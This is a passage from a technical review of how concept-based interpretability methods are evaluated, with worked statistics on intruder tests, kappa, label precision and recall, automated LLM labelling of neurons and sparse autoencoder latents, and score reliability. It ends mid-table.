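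Two later studies of the same image classifier, Inception-V3, report much higher agreement, but they measured assent. In *Uncovering Unique Concept Vectors through Latent Space Decomposition*, Graziani, O'Mahony and colleagues (2023) started from directions in which the activations vary most, kept those that strongly affected the output, and used clustering to split directions that mixed unrelated things. For example, one direction for "police van" responded to both police lettering and the chests of dogs.

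The study's 30 participants answered ten intruder questions, each with four images from one concept and one from another. The images showed only the region where the concept was most active. Participants found the intruder 88% of the time. They also labelled concepts and said whether they agreed with other participants' labels. Agreement was above 91% for every question, but it was lower for concepts from dog breeds than for the rest because participants disagreed about which animal they were looking at.

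*Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors* (O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues, 2023) clustered the 100 images that most activated each neuron. One neuron responded to both apples and sports fields, and the method split it into two concept vectors. Eight participants, three of them experts, answered four intruder questions without a mistake. They also judged whether given labels fitted four sets of images, and agreed in 31 of 32 judgments (97%). The one disagreement came from an expert who wanted to replace "curvy" with "sinusoidal".

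| Study | Participants | Intruder accuracy | Agreement on words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghorbani and colleagues | 30 | 99% | 56% wrote the most common word |
| Graziani and colleagues | 30 | 88% | More than 91% accepted another participant's label |
| O'Mahony and colleagues | 8 | 100% | 97% accepted a given label |

Assent can be far higher than agreement on a name, even when the same people see the same pictures. Suppose 17 out of 30 people write "wheel", 7 write "tyre" and 6 write "car part". Agreement on the most common word is 57%, but if all 30 then accept the label "wheel", assent is 100%. The last column of the table is therefore no evidence that the 2023 concepts are easier to recognise than ACE's.

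Asking people whether they agree with a label also favours vague labels, since everyone would have to accept "object" for a set of wheels. Researchers could check for this by also offering wrong labels, preferably those of similar concepts. A 97% acceptance rate would be impressive if people accepted only 5% of the wrong labels, but much less so if they accepted half of them. Neither study reports an acceptance rate for wrong labels.

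### Agreement beyond chance

When people answer yes or no, they often agree by chance, especially if one answer is much more common. Suppose two raters judge whether each of 100 clusters is meaningful:

| | Second rater: yes | Second rater: no |
|---|---|---|
| First rater: yes | 80 | 8 |
| First rater: no | 7 | 5 |

They agree on 85 clusters. But the first rater says yes 88% of the time and the second 87% of the time. If they answered at random with these frequencies, they would agree on a proportion

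P_e = 0.88 × 0.87 + 0.12 × 0.13 = 0.78

Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the raters fill:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e) = (0.85 − 0.78) / (1 − 0.78) ≈ 0.31

where P_o is the observed agreement. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Here it is low because almost all the agreement is on the common answer. Of the 20 clusters that at least one rater rejected, they both rejected only 5.

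The same observed agreement can give a very different kappa. If the raters had agreed on 43 meaningful and 42 meaningless clusters, with the same 15 disagreements, P_e would be 0.50 and kappa 0.70. Kappas from two studies are therefore hard to compare unless raters gave each answer about as often in one study as in the other.

Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two raters. P_o becomes the share of rater pairs who agree on an item, averaged over all items, and P_e is the sum of the squares of each answer's share of all ratings.

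### Clusters of words

Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022) used Fleiss' kappa in a larger study of discovered concepts, *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*. They grouped words into 1,000 clusters by their activations in BERT's last layer, then drew 279 of the clusters at random. Three annotators saw each cluster's words in their original sentences and judged whether the cluster was meaningful, and whether it would still be meaningful if merged with its neighbour in the cluster hierarchy. For example, a cluster of US rock bands and one of UK rock bands merge into a cluster of rock bands.

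After resolving their disagreements, the annotators judged 243 of the 279 clusters (87%) and 142 of 187 merged clusters (76%) to be meaningful. Fleiss' kappa was 0.61 for the clusters and 0.64 for the merged clusters, both substantial agreement on a common scale. If the annotators originally said yes about 87% of the time, a kappa of 0.61 means that pairs of them agreed on roughly 91% of the clusters.

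The random sample is a strength because it allows an estimate for all 1,000 clusters, with a margin of error of three to four percentage points. The use of full sentences is also a strength. Two neighbouring clusters both consisted of decimal numbers such as 9.6, but the numbers in one were percentages and those in the other were amounts of money. An annotator who saw only the numbers could not have told the clusters apart.

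However, Dalvi and colleagues set a generous standard for "meaningful". They accepted any shared linguistic property, such as a topic, a prefix or a hyphen. A shared pattern of capital letters was enough, and 23% of the clusters have one. The study also had no control with random groups of words, which might sometimes share such a property too, as some random sets of sentences did in Bolukbasi and colleagues' study.

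The kappa values also measure only whether annotators agreed that a cluster had a meaning, not whether they agreed on what it was. Annotators could write a new label or choose one from a list of those already in use, which grew to 174. The list saved time and kept the wording consistent, but choosing from it is more like accepting a suggested label than coming up with one.

### Intruders in text

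Text concepts do less well than image concepts in intruder tests. In *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery*, participants from Prolific, an online survey recruitment platform, saw four highlighted texts and picked the one that didn't belong. The study tested four discovery methods on seven classification tasks, including film reviews, news articles and citations in scientific papers, with 20 concepts per method for each task.

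| Method | How it finds concepts | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy | Average over the seven tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECO-Concept | Trains with feedback from a language model | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| COCKATIEL | Non-negative matrix factorisation | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| ConceptSHAP | Yeh and colleagues' completeness method | 0.43 | 0.85 | 0.59 |
| ProtoTEx | Compares texts with learned prototypes | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.57 |

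These accuracies aren't directly comparable with those for images, because guessing is right more often with four options than with six. Suppose participants recognise the intruder in a proportion r of the questions and guess in the rest. Then

accuracy = r + (1 − r)/m, so r = (accuracy − 1/m) / (1 − 1/m)

The value of r is 0.99 for ACE, 0.85 for the concepts of Graziani and colleagues (with five images per question), and 0.74 on average for ECO-Concept. It is only 0.13 for ProtoTEx on scientific citations, so participants were mostly guessing there.

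The lower scores may be partly due to the medium, since people can compare six pictures at a glance but have to read four texts. The studies also selected concepts differently. The text study tested every concept each method returned, including ones without clear meaning, while ACE discards scattered clusters before anyone sees them.

ECO-Concept's lead is partly a result of its training. A language model summarises each concept and uses the summary to highlight matching passages in other texts, and the method adjusts the concepts until the highlights fit. This process favours concepts that are easy to describe, which should also make intruders easier to spot. Some of the differences between methods are also very small. Three people answered each question, giving only 60 answers per method on each task. On Twitter news, 52 were correct for ECO-Concept and 51 each for COCKATIEL and ConceptSHAP.

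### Predicting the network's output

A more demanding test is whether people who know the concepts can predict what the network will do. Ramaswamy and colleagues ran such a test with 125 participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The concepts came from a labelled dataset, so participants didn't have to work out what each concept meant.

Each participant judged ten photographs. Three groups received explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and ticked the ones they saw in each photograph. A computer turned the ticks into a score for each of four scene classes, and participants chose the class they thought the network had predicted. A fourth group saw no concepts, only ten example images for each class.

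| Explanation | Share of concepts recognised | Prediction accuracy | Median time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 64.8% | 17.4 seconds |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 63.2% | 27.5 seconds |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 63.6% | 46.2 seconds |
| Example images | – | 60.0% | 11.6 seconds |

Participants chose the correct class 64.8% of the time with concepts and 60.0% with example images, while guessing among four classes would give 25%. The example images also took less time. The difference in accuracy may well be chance, because the standard deviations were 23.9 and 30.2 percentage points. If the groups were about equal in size and the standard deviations describe variation between participants, the standard error of the difference is about 7 points.

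For the three concept groups, Ramaswamy and colleagues calculated the accuracy in the table from the participants' ticks, taking the class with the highest score, rather than from the participants' own choices of class. They used only photographs for which correct ticks would lead to the network's prediction, so perfect recognition would have given 100%. The 35-point shortfall comes from ticks that differed from the dataset's labels, though some of those labels may be wrong.

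The recognition rate is the share of the concepts in a photograph that participants ticked, and false ticks don't lower it. Someone who ticked every box would score 100%, and someone who ticked half of them at random would score about 50%. Without the rate of false ticks, it is hard to say how much better than guessing 56.8% is. The decline from 8 to 32 concepts could also mean that people become more reluctant to tick boxes when there are many.

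Still, these participants missed many of the concepts even though they were given everyday words for them, such as "bed". Concepts found by discovery methods would probably be harder to recognise when their names are uncertain, and these methods often return far more than 32 concepts.

#### Better predictions from incoherent concepts

Explanations helped much more in the study with Prolific participants. The participants first classified 20 beer reviews and 20 news articles without an explanation, then saw an explanation and predicted the model's output. The table compares their accuracy with the intruder results for the same methods.

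| Explanation | Beer: intruder | Beer: prediction | News: intruder | News: prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.81 | – | 0.71 |
| ECO-Concept | 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| COCKATIEL | 0.63 | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| ProtoTEx | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.48 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.78 |

On beer reviews, ProtoTEx's concepts were so incoherent that participants found the intruder only half the time, yet its explanations raised prediction accuracy from 0.81 to 0.95. One likely reason is that the explanations also showed how much each concept contributed to the choice between classes, so participants could follow the larger contribution without understanding the concepts. To test this, researchers could show another group the contributions without the concepts.

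This may also explain why concepts helped here but not in Ramaswamy and colleagues' study, where participants had to find the concepts in the photograph themselves. Here, the method had already found the concepts and highlighted the relevant text.

#### Guessing from a word cloud

Garg, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models*, asked people to guess a model's judgment from a concept alone. Their method, CLVQ-VAE, assigns each word in a text to one entry in a fixed list of concept vectors. For each of 19 sentences from film reviews, they found the word that contributed most to the model's judgment of the review as positive or negative. They then drew a word cloud of all the words assigned to the same concept. Fourteen annotators saw the cloud without the sentence and guessed the model's judgment. The annotators also did this with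 word clouds from an older clustering method.

| Method | Fleiss' kappa | Guesses that matched the model | Average confidence, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLVQ-VAE | 0.864 | 78.2% | 8.4 |
| Clustering | 0.59 | 54.1% | 6.0 |

The kappa here measures agreement on "positive" or "negative", not on what the concept is. Two annotators could both guess "negative" from a word cloud containing "dull" and "mess", even if one thought the concept was boredom and the other bad writing.

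In the clustering result, annotators mostly drew the same conclusion from a cloud, but that conclusion matched the model's output hardly more often than a coin toss would. The kappa of 0.59 means that pairs of annotators agreed about 80% of the time, if the two answers were about equally common.

Garg and colleagues also separated the model's judgment from the true sentiment. The model had misjudged about half of their sentences, so annotators could not have succeeded just by recognising whether the review was positive. Theirs is the only one of these studies in which the right answer often depended on the model's mistakes.

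They defend the small sample by arguing that word clouds are tiring to interpret and that a kappa of 0.864 is strong evidence of reliability. But high agreement shows only that 14 annotators are enough. If the annotators give nearly the same answer for each cloud, the precision of the comparison depends on the number of sentences, which is only 19. A match rate of 78% corresponds to about 15 sentences and 54% to about 10. For 15 out of 19, the 95% confidence interval runs from 54% to 94%.

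### How far the results generalise

Image studies have the same problem of testing few concepts. Ghorbani and colleagues tested 15 of ACE's concepts for coherence, and O'Mahony and colleagues asked only four intruder questions. Even if half of a method's concepts were incoherent, a random sample of four would contain only coherent ones about 6% of the time. With a sample of 15, the chance would be about 1 in 33,000. Adding participants gives a better estimate for the sampled concepts but no information about the rest.

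The results also depend on which concepts are tested. To avoid picking the best ones, O'Mahony and colleagues used the first eight neurons in the layer and chose images at random from each concept's strongest examples. But their method had already removed outliers and every cluster with fewer than five images. People who see only the strongest examples also can't tell whether a name fits the weaker ones.

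The difficulty of an intruder test depends on the intruder. Suppose a cluster contains wheels and round headlamps. Participants will easily pick out a patch of grass, but most might miss a dinner plate. O'Mahony and colleagues took their intruders from other concepts of the same neuron. These intruders may still be obvious, because the method splits a neuron when its images form distinct groups in activation space. For example, the intruder could be an apple among football pitches. A harder test would take the intruder from the most similar concept in the whole dictionary.

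#### Agreement about the pictures

A high score on an intruder test shows that the images are well sorted, but not that the network uses the property they share. In ACE's intruder test, participants found 97% of the intruders for the hand-labelled concepts, although people had sorted those images without using the network. Even a large study with difficult intruders could have this limitation.

A suitable control would apply the same discovery method to a network with random weights, or group the image segments by colour and texture alone. If people found the intruders just as easily, the score would be weak evidence of what the trained network had learned. Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators found patterns for random directions in BERT, which suggests that this is a real possibility.

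Low agreement is also ambiguous. Dalvi and colleagues point out that BERT may have learned relations between words that people cannot see, so the model may still use the 36 clusters in which people found no meaning. In other cases, participants may lack the vocabulary to name a concept. Graziani and colleagues' participants disagreed about dog breeds that a dog breeder might have named at once. By Freiesleben's definition, one such expert is enough to make a concept human, even if most participants cannot name it.

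## Whether the label fits the concept

A concept can be coherent and still have the wrong label. In most of the studies with people, participants judged a label against a concept's strongest examples, but a label should also match how the concept responds to every other input. If "dog" is the right label, the concept should be active when a picture shows a dog and inactive when it doesn't.

Two numbers measure how well this prediction holds:

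precision = (inputs that activate the concept and fit the label) / (all inputs that activate the concept)

recall = (inputs that activate the concept and fit the label) / (all inputs that fit the label)

Imagine a concept whose twenty strongest images all show dogs. It is active on 1,000 images, and 400 of them show dogs. The whole dataset has 2,000 images of dogs. The label "dog" then has a precision of 400/1,000 = 0.40 and a recall of 400/2,000 = 0.20. The F1 score combines the two and is high only if both are high:

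F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.16 / 0.60 ≈ 0.27

The label "dog" fits all twenty of the images that activate the concept most strongly, but most of the images that activate it don't show a dog. The concept also doesn't activate on most images of dogs.

A label has low precision if it is too narrow and low recall if it is too broad. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates this with a neuron that is active only for pets. The six test images show two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo.

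| Label | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

Oikarinen and colleagues swap the names "precision" and "recall" because they treat the label as the prediction and the neuron's activity as the outcome. The swap doesn't change F1.

When people see the images that activate a neuron most strongly and judge whether its label fits them, the test measures only the label's precision. If all the images show pets, the labels "animal" and "pet" would both get a perfect score.

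### Overlap with labelled regions

The overlap score from network dissection penalises both errors. Let A be all the pixels where a channel's activation is above a high cut-off, and L all the pixels that people have marked as showing the concept. The score, also known as intersection over union, is

IoU = |A ∩ L| / |A ∪ L| = |A ∩ L| / (|A| + |L| − |A ∩ L|)

The method's threshold of 0.04 for a match is very low. If we count images instead of pixels, the dog concept has an overlap of 400 / (1,000 + 2,000 − 400) = 0.15, almost four times the threshold. The overlap equals F1 / (2 − F1), so an overlap of 0.04 corresponds to an F1 of about 0.08. Two regions of equal size can match even if they share less than 8% of their area.

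However, a label with low overlap can still correctly describe which images activate the channel. A channel that responds to the noses of all dogs and to nothing else would identify every dog picture correctly. But if noses cover a tenth of the area marked as "dog", the channel's overlap with "dog" can't exceed 0.10.

### Automated interpretation

A sparse autoencoder can have tens of thousands of latents, too many for people to label by hand, so researchers use language models both to write the labels and to test them. *Group-SAE* (2024) follows a typical procedure:

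1. Run text through the model under study, here 10 million tokens, and record where each latent is active.
2. Give a language model, the explainer, some excerpts for one latent. In this case there were ten excerpts that activate the latent and ten random ones, each 32 tokens long. The explainer writes a label.
3. Give a second language model, the scorer, the label and a set of excerpts without their activations. The scorer predicts where the latent is active.
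4. Compare the predictions with the recorded activations. The result is the automated interpretation score.

The excerpts in step 3 should differ from those in step 2. Otherwise a label can score well by describing a peculiarity of the excerpts the explainer saw.

The scorer can make several kinds of prediction. In simulation, it predicts how strongly the latent is active at each token, and the score is usually the correlation between predicted and actual strengths. In detection, it predicts only whether a whole excerpt activates the latent. In fuzzing, it makes a similar prediction about single tokens.

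Simulation is the more demanding test. Suppose a latent's actual strengths on four words are 0, 0, 2 and 10, and the scorer predicts 0, 0, 10 and 2. The scorer has identified both active words, but because it swapped their strengths, the correlation is only 0.06. Simulation also needs more computing power and a more capable scorer, according to *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025).

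*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) reports average detection scores between 0.70 and 0.83 for several trained autoencoders and 0.54 for one with random starting weights. The same labels got higher scores when a larger model did the scoring, so a score reflects the scorer's ability as well as the label's quality. A high score also doesn't show that training produced the concept, since Heap and colleagues found high scores in random networks.

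#### Rare concepts and balanced tests

Many tests use about as many active inputs as inactive ones, although most latents are rarely active. Suppose a scorer judges that a latent's label fits 80% of the excerpts that activate the latent and 20% of those that don't. In a balanced test, the scorer is right 80% of the time. But if the latent is active in only 1% of ordinary excerpts, then out of 10,000 excerpts the scorer will say the label fits 80 of the 100 active ones and 1,980 of the 9,900 inactive ones. Only about 4% of the excerpts it says fit the label actually activate the latent.

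Oikarinen and colleagues designed two sanity checks for problems of this kind. Both start with a list of which inputs fit the correct label:

- In the missing labels test, they delete half of the entries at random, which imitates a label that is too narrow.
- In the extra labels test, they add random inputs until the list is twice as long, which imitates a label that is too broad.

A good score should fall in both tests. Oikarinen and colleagues counted a score as passing if it dropped by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, in over 90% of cases. Only five of the 18 scores they examined passed: correlation, cosine similarity, F1, the overlap score and the area under the precision-recall curve. Replacing the random extra inputs with real broader categories gave essentially the same results.

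Accuracy failed because it depends mostly on inputs that neither activate the neuron nor fit the label. If a neuron is active on 10 inputs out of 10,000, a label that fits exactly those 10 has an accuracy of 1. If the label also fits 10 other inputs, the ten errors lower accuracy only to 0.999, while F1 falls from 1 to 0.67.

Correlation passed the test with randomly chosen inputs but failed when half of the inputs came from the neuron's strongest activations. Oikarinen and colleagues also compared the two sampling methods on neurons whose correct labels they knew, such as the output neurons of a classifier. They measured how well a score ranks correct neuron-label pairs above incorrect ones, with 1 for a perfect ranking. Correlation reached 0.88 with random inputs and 0.66 with the half-and-half sample, so the choice of test inputs can matter as much as the formula.

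### High-scoring labels on new sentences

In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 label about 300,000 neurons of the language model GPT-2 XL, and scored the labels by simulation. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, drew 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose labels had scored at least 0.8. They tested each label in two ways:

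- To measure recall, they had another language model list 20 words or phrases that fit the label, put them into sentences and checked whether the neuron was active.
- To measure precision, they searched a large body of text for passages that activate the neuron and checked whether the label fits them.

GPT-4's labels for neurons had an average recall of 0.64, precision of 0.50 and F1 of 0.56. (Huang and colleagues also use the names "recall" and "precision" the other way round.) For example, a neuron labelled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another. Labels paired with random neurons had an F1 of zero, so GPT-4's labels did contain information. But about half of the text that activated the neurons did not fit their labels.

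The original score could miss such errors because it used only ten excerpts per neuron, five with the strongest activations and five random ones. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that is active only on "2000", with the label "years 2000 and 2001". The label is wrong about 2001, but the test can reveal this only if one of the five random excerpts contains "2001". If a fraction n of all excerpts do, the probability of this is

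1 − (1 − n)⁵ ≈ 5n

If one excerpt in a thousand mentions 2001, the wrong label has a 99.5% chance of a perfect score.

Among the 300 labels, the original score had a correlation of −0.1 with F1. But all the labels had scores between 0.8 and 1, and a correlation within such a narrow range can be weak even if the score separates good labels from very bad ones.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the labels identify neurons that the model uses. They gave the model prompts such as "The year after 2023 is" and replaced the values of some neurons with their values from a prompt about another year. On most tasks, replacing neurons chosen by their labels changed the answer about as often as replacing random ones. Replacing neurons chosen because they were active on the right words had a much larger effect. So the model had neurons that mattered for these tasks, but GPT-4's labels were a poor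 way to find them.

The error rates may be lower for sparse autoencoder latents and for newer explainers. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026), for example, describes a system that proposes several labels for a latent of Gemma-2-2B, then refines and ranks them. But if the system refines a label using the same excerpts that are used for the final score, a higher score may only mean that the label fits those excerpts better.

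### Labels from concept induction

In *Toward a Neurosymbolic Understanding of Hidden Neuron Activations*, Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2026) tested labels on newly retrieved images. Their group at Kansas State University trained a classifier to distinguish ten kinds of scene, such as kitchens and streets, and labelled the 64 neurons in its last hidden layer.

For each neuron, they collected positive images, which activate it to at least 80% of its maximum, and negative images, which activate it to at most 20%. A method called concept induction then searched a hierarchy of about two million categories from Wikipedia for a label that fits the objects in the positive images but not those in the negative ones. It ranks labels by coverage:

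coverage = (positive images that fit the label + negative images that don't) / (all positive and negative images)

Dalal and colleagues then searched Google Images for each label and ran the results through the network. They considered a label confirmed if at least 80% of its images activated the neuron.

Fourteen neurons were never active. The labels of the other 50 all had a coverage of at least 0.96, but only 20 passed the new test. The label "paper towels and jar" had a coverage of 0.999, yet none of the new images for it activated the neuron. Coverage is the same measure as accuracy, which failed both of Oikarinen and colleagues' checks. If ten of 1,000 images are positive, a label that fits none of the images still has a coverage of 0.99, because it correctly excludes the 990 negative ones.

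Dalal and colleagues tested the 20 confirmed labels on another set of images, checking whether each neuron was more active on images for its own label than on the rest. Nineteen labels passed. "Building" failed because its neuron was active on 73% of the other images, compared with 81% of the images for "building".

Passing the test shows that a label is associated with a neuron's activity, but not that it is the right label. Neuron 1 passed with both "crosswalk", from concept induction, and "street scene", which GPT-4 had proposed. Almost every picture of a crosswalk is a street scene, so a neuron for streets would respond to crosswalks too. Deciding between the labels requires testing the neuron on street scenes without crosswalks. Some images of cars on roads and of fire hydrants activated the neuron, which suggests that "crosswalk" is too narrow.

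#### The replication

In *Evaluation of Concept Induction in Explainable AI Using Multiple Datasets*, Akkamahadevi, Dalal and Hitzler repeated the procedure with the original ten scene types and four other sets.

| Scene types | Labels that reached the final test | Labels that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Original ten | 19 | 15 |
| Second set of ten | 23 | 17 |
| All 30 from the first three sets | 19 | 19 |
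| 50 | 8 | 7 |

Fifteen labels passed in the remaining set, a third group of ten scene types. The method evidently works for more than one trained network, although the same research group did the replication.

The number of validated labels overstates how much the labels reveal. In the second set, ten of the 17 were "mountain". Those ten neurons may well differ in ways that affect how the network works, but their shared label doesn't show those differences.

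Akkamahadevi and colleagues also report that neuron 22's label changed from "skyscraper" to "bus and autobus" when they repeated the experiment with the original scenes. They attribute this partly to randomness in training. But they had trained a new network, and the numbering of neurons in a hidden layer is arbitrary, so there was no reason to expect neuron 22 to have the same role, and the change isn't evidence that the labelling method is unstable.

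#### The error margin

The 80% rule ignores what else activates a neuron, so the group added an error margin in *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels* (Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler). The margin is the share of images without the labelled object that still activate the neuron above a chosen level. For the neuron labelled "buffet", 12.4% of images without a buffet activated it above 20% of its maximum.

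The margin is the share of images without a buffet that activate the neuron at that level. The group interprets it to mean that when the neuron is active at that level, "buffet" is wrong in at most about 12.4% of cases, which does not follow. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 images show a buffet, and the neuron is activated by all 10 of them and by 12.4% of the other 990, or about 123 images. "Buffet" is then wrong for 123 of the 133 images that activate the neuron, or 92%.

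The margin can also change with the dataset. For "buffet", it rose to 25.8% on images from ADE20K. The group reports that margins were generally lower on ADE20K. However, its combined test included only concepts that had already shown a significant difference, which biases the test towards that conclusion.

Labels were more specific to groups of neurons than to single neurons. One "skyscraper" neuron was active on 99% of skyscraper images, but also on 70% of other images. When the researchers required four neurons with related labels to be active together, recall fell to 81%, but only 13% of other images met the requirement.

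### Whether the named concept is in the picture

An explanation can also name a concept that the picture doesn't show. Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett (2025), in *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, looked for such errors in post-hoc concept bottleneck models. These models take a trained network, learn a CAV for each named concept, and use the concept values to predict the class. Here they used 112 concepts, such as "white throat", to classify birds into 200 species. People had chosen the concepts in advance, so poor results can't be due to a discovery method that found something people can't name.

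Aysel and colleagues propose three metrics:

- Global importance compares a concept's weights for all the species with how strongly annotators associate it with each species. The score is the cosine between the two lists.
- Existence is the share of the most important concepts that are really present in the image. A concept's importance is its value for the image multiplied by its weight for the predicted species.
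- Location is the share of the most important concepts whose heatmap covers the right part of the bird.

The results were poor on all three. Many global scores were close to zero or negative, including −0.63 for "black eye colour". The most important concept was present in only 49% of the test images, and in 55% of those the model classified correctly. For an American redstart, which has a black throat, the most important concept was "white throat".

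For the location metric, Aysel and colleagues checked whether the most active twelfth of the image contained the centre of the relevant body part. For the most important concept, it did 13% of the time, and the most active half did 59% of the time. Randomly placed regions of the same sizes would contain the centre about 8% and 50% of the time, so the heatmaps did only slightly better than chance.

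The location result is the clearest evidence of poor alignment, because the other two metrics can penalise a correct model. Suppose a concept is typical of the first two of three species, and its weights for the three are (1, 1, −1). Their cosine similarity with the annotation (1, 1, 0) is 0.82. Subtracting 2 from every weight gives (−1, −1, −3) and lowers the cosine to −0.43, but the predictions stay the same because the scores of all three species fall by the same amount for any given image.

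The existence metric has a similar problem with concepts that matter because they are absent. If "white throat" has a negative value for an image and a negative weight for the redstart, their product is positive, so the concept counts as important. "No white throat" would be a good reason to predict a redstart, but the metric records an error. When Aysel and colleagues ranked concepts by their values alone, the top concept was present in 84% of the images. Many of the errors therefore arise when the model combines concept values with weights, rather than from concept vectors failing to detect what their names describe.

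Aysel and colleagues themselves describe the metrics as sanity checks that don't directly measure how useful an explanation is.

### Vague labels and concepts without a short name

Precision and recall are well defined only if it is clear which inputs fit the label. Huang and colleagues found the phrase "related to" in more than 30% of GPT-4's labels. Other labels, such as "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", don't make clear whether the neuron should be active on a question mark. Huang and colleagues excluded ambiguous sentences from their tests, so vagueness alone can't explain the low F1.

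Overly broad labels can score well in automated tests. Suppose a latent is active only on mentions of pizza, and its label is "words related to food". Few random excerpts mention food, so a scorer can easily use the label to tell the pizza excerpts from the random ones. But if only one in 50 mentions of food is about pizza, the latent's recall as a detector of food is 0.02. Adding excerpts about pasta and burgers to the test would expose the problem.

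Huang and colleagues suggest that explanations may be better written in a programming language than in English. For a latent that tracks spelling, a short program can specify exactly which words should activate it. Such a program is much harder to write for "sarcasm", and many users couldn't read the program.

Some concepts have no short label. When a neuron responds to several unrelated things, Oikarinen and colleagues use a label that joins them with "or". Anthropic, for example, describes a neuron that is active for Korean text and three other kinds of text. If each kind made up a quarter of its activity, and the neuron responded to all Korean text, the label "Korean text" would have a precision of 0.25, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.40. A label that lists all four kinds could reach an F1 of 1, but the neuron still wouldn't represent a single concept. Since a long enough list can describe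 almost any pattern of activity, scores are comparable only between labels of similar length.

A concept may also be coherent but have no name, like the sweater texture that Freiesleben imagines. A low score could result from a concept like this, a badly written label or a weak scorer. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* proposes leaving out the label and judging the examples directly, for instance with intruder tests. Using both kinds of test would help locate the problem. If a latent passes a difficult intruder test but its label predicts its activity badly, it makes sense to look for a better label. If several explainers and people with relevant expertise can't find one, the concept may have no short name.

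## How reliable the evaluation scores are

A concept can get a low score because its label is bad or because the scorer is weak, so researchers have to test the scores too. If a language model scores the same label twice and gives 0.60, then 0.80, the score is unreliable. If it gives 0.80 every time to the label "food" for a latent that is active only on pizza, the score is reliable but not valid, because it doesn't reflect that the label is too broad. Both terms come from measurement theory, which psychologists use to evaluate tests of ability and personality.

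### Reliability

Measurement theory treats an observed score X as the sum of a true score T and a random error E. If the error is unrelated to the true score, then across a set of concepts

reliability = Var(T) / Var(X) = Var(T) / (Var(T) + Var(E))

Researchers can't observe true scores directly, but they can estimate how much of the variance in the measured scores comes from them. To do this, they score the same concepts twice and correlate the two sets of results. The usual minimum for this test-retest correlation is 0.9, which requires the standard deviation of the error to be at most a third of the standard deviation of the true scores.

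Suppose the true scores of 200 labels have a standard deviation of 0.15, and each scoring adds an error with a standard deviation of 0.05. The reliability is then 0.90. If researchers keep only the better labels, whose true scores have a standard deviation of 0.05, the reliability falls to 0.50, even though the scoring error is the same. A reliability figure therefore applies only to sets of concepts whose true scores vary about as much as those in the original set.

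A score without any randomness always passes a retest, but it may still depend on which texts the researchers use. To measure this, they can split the texts into J batches, score every concept on each batch and compute Cronbach's alpha:

α = J/(J − 1) × (Var(X_all) − Σ Var(X_j)) / Var(X_all)

X_j is a concept's score on batch j, and X_all is the sum of its scores over all batches. Alpha is 0 if the batches are unrelated and 1 if they give identical scores. If the scores on ten batches each have a variance of 1 and every pair has a correlation of 0.5, Var(X_all) is 55 and alpha is 0.91. A total over ten batches can thus be consistent even if the score on any single batch is unreliable.

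When people rate concepts on a scale, researchers also check inter-rater reliability. Cohen's and Fleiss' kappa suit yes-or-no judgments. For ratings that put concepts in order, Kendall's τ compares every pair of concepts:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / (all pairs)

If two raters rank four concepts and disagree only about the order of the middle two, they agree on five of the six pairs, so τ is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

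### Validity

Concurrent validity is the correlation between a score and a measure that researchers already trust. For example, an automatic score for how understandable concepts are should correlate with people's ratings of the same concepts.

Sometimes researchers can compare an explanation with a known answer. Kim and colleagues tested TCAV this way, as Yeh and colleagues describe in their 2022 review. They trained classifiers on pictures of objects such as cabs, each with a caption naming the object. They varied the noise in the pictures and captions to obtain some classifiers that relied on the object and others that relied on the caption, and confirmed this by checking how well each classifier did with only one of the two cues. Fifty people then had to work out which cue a classifier used. They were almost always right when they saw TCAV scores, but only 52% were right when they saw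 saliency maps, which highlight important pixels. TCAV had an advantage because the analysts had already supplied the two concepts in question.

Properties such as faithfulness usually have no trusted measure or known answer to check a score against, so researchers examine construct validity, the degree to which a score behaves as a measure of that property should. Different measures of faithfulness should correlate with one another (convergent validity) and less with measures of other properties, such as readability (divergent validity).

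Unreliable scores weaken all these correlations. If r is the correlation between two sets of true scores, the observed correlation is about

r × √(reliability of the first score × reliability of the second score)

With a true correlation of 0.9 and reliabilities of 0.8, the observed correlation is only 0.72.

### Testing measures of faithfulness and readability

Li and colleagues, who defined the small-step and ablation edits, applied these tests to seven measures of faithfulness and seven of readability. They sampled 100 neurons and 100 sparse autoencoder latents from the middle layer of Pythia-70M and scored them on ten batches of text totaling about 328,000 tokens.

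Each measure of faithfulness combines one of the two edits with a way of measuring the change in output. Most readability measures take the tokens that activate a concept most, along with the context words that contribute most to that activation, and measure how similar these words are. Some count how often two words occur together, and others compare the words' embeddings. Another version uses the tokens that the concept makes more likely in the output. The remaining measure, LLM-Score, is an automated interpretation score for which GPT-4 writes a label and then simulates the activations.

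Four of the 14 measures fell below the 0.9 standard:

| Measure | What it uses | Test it failed |
|---|---|---|
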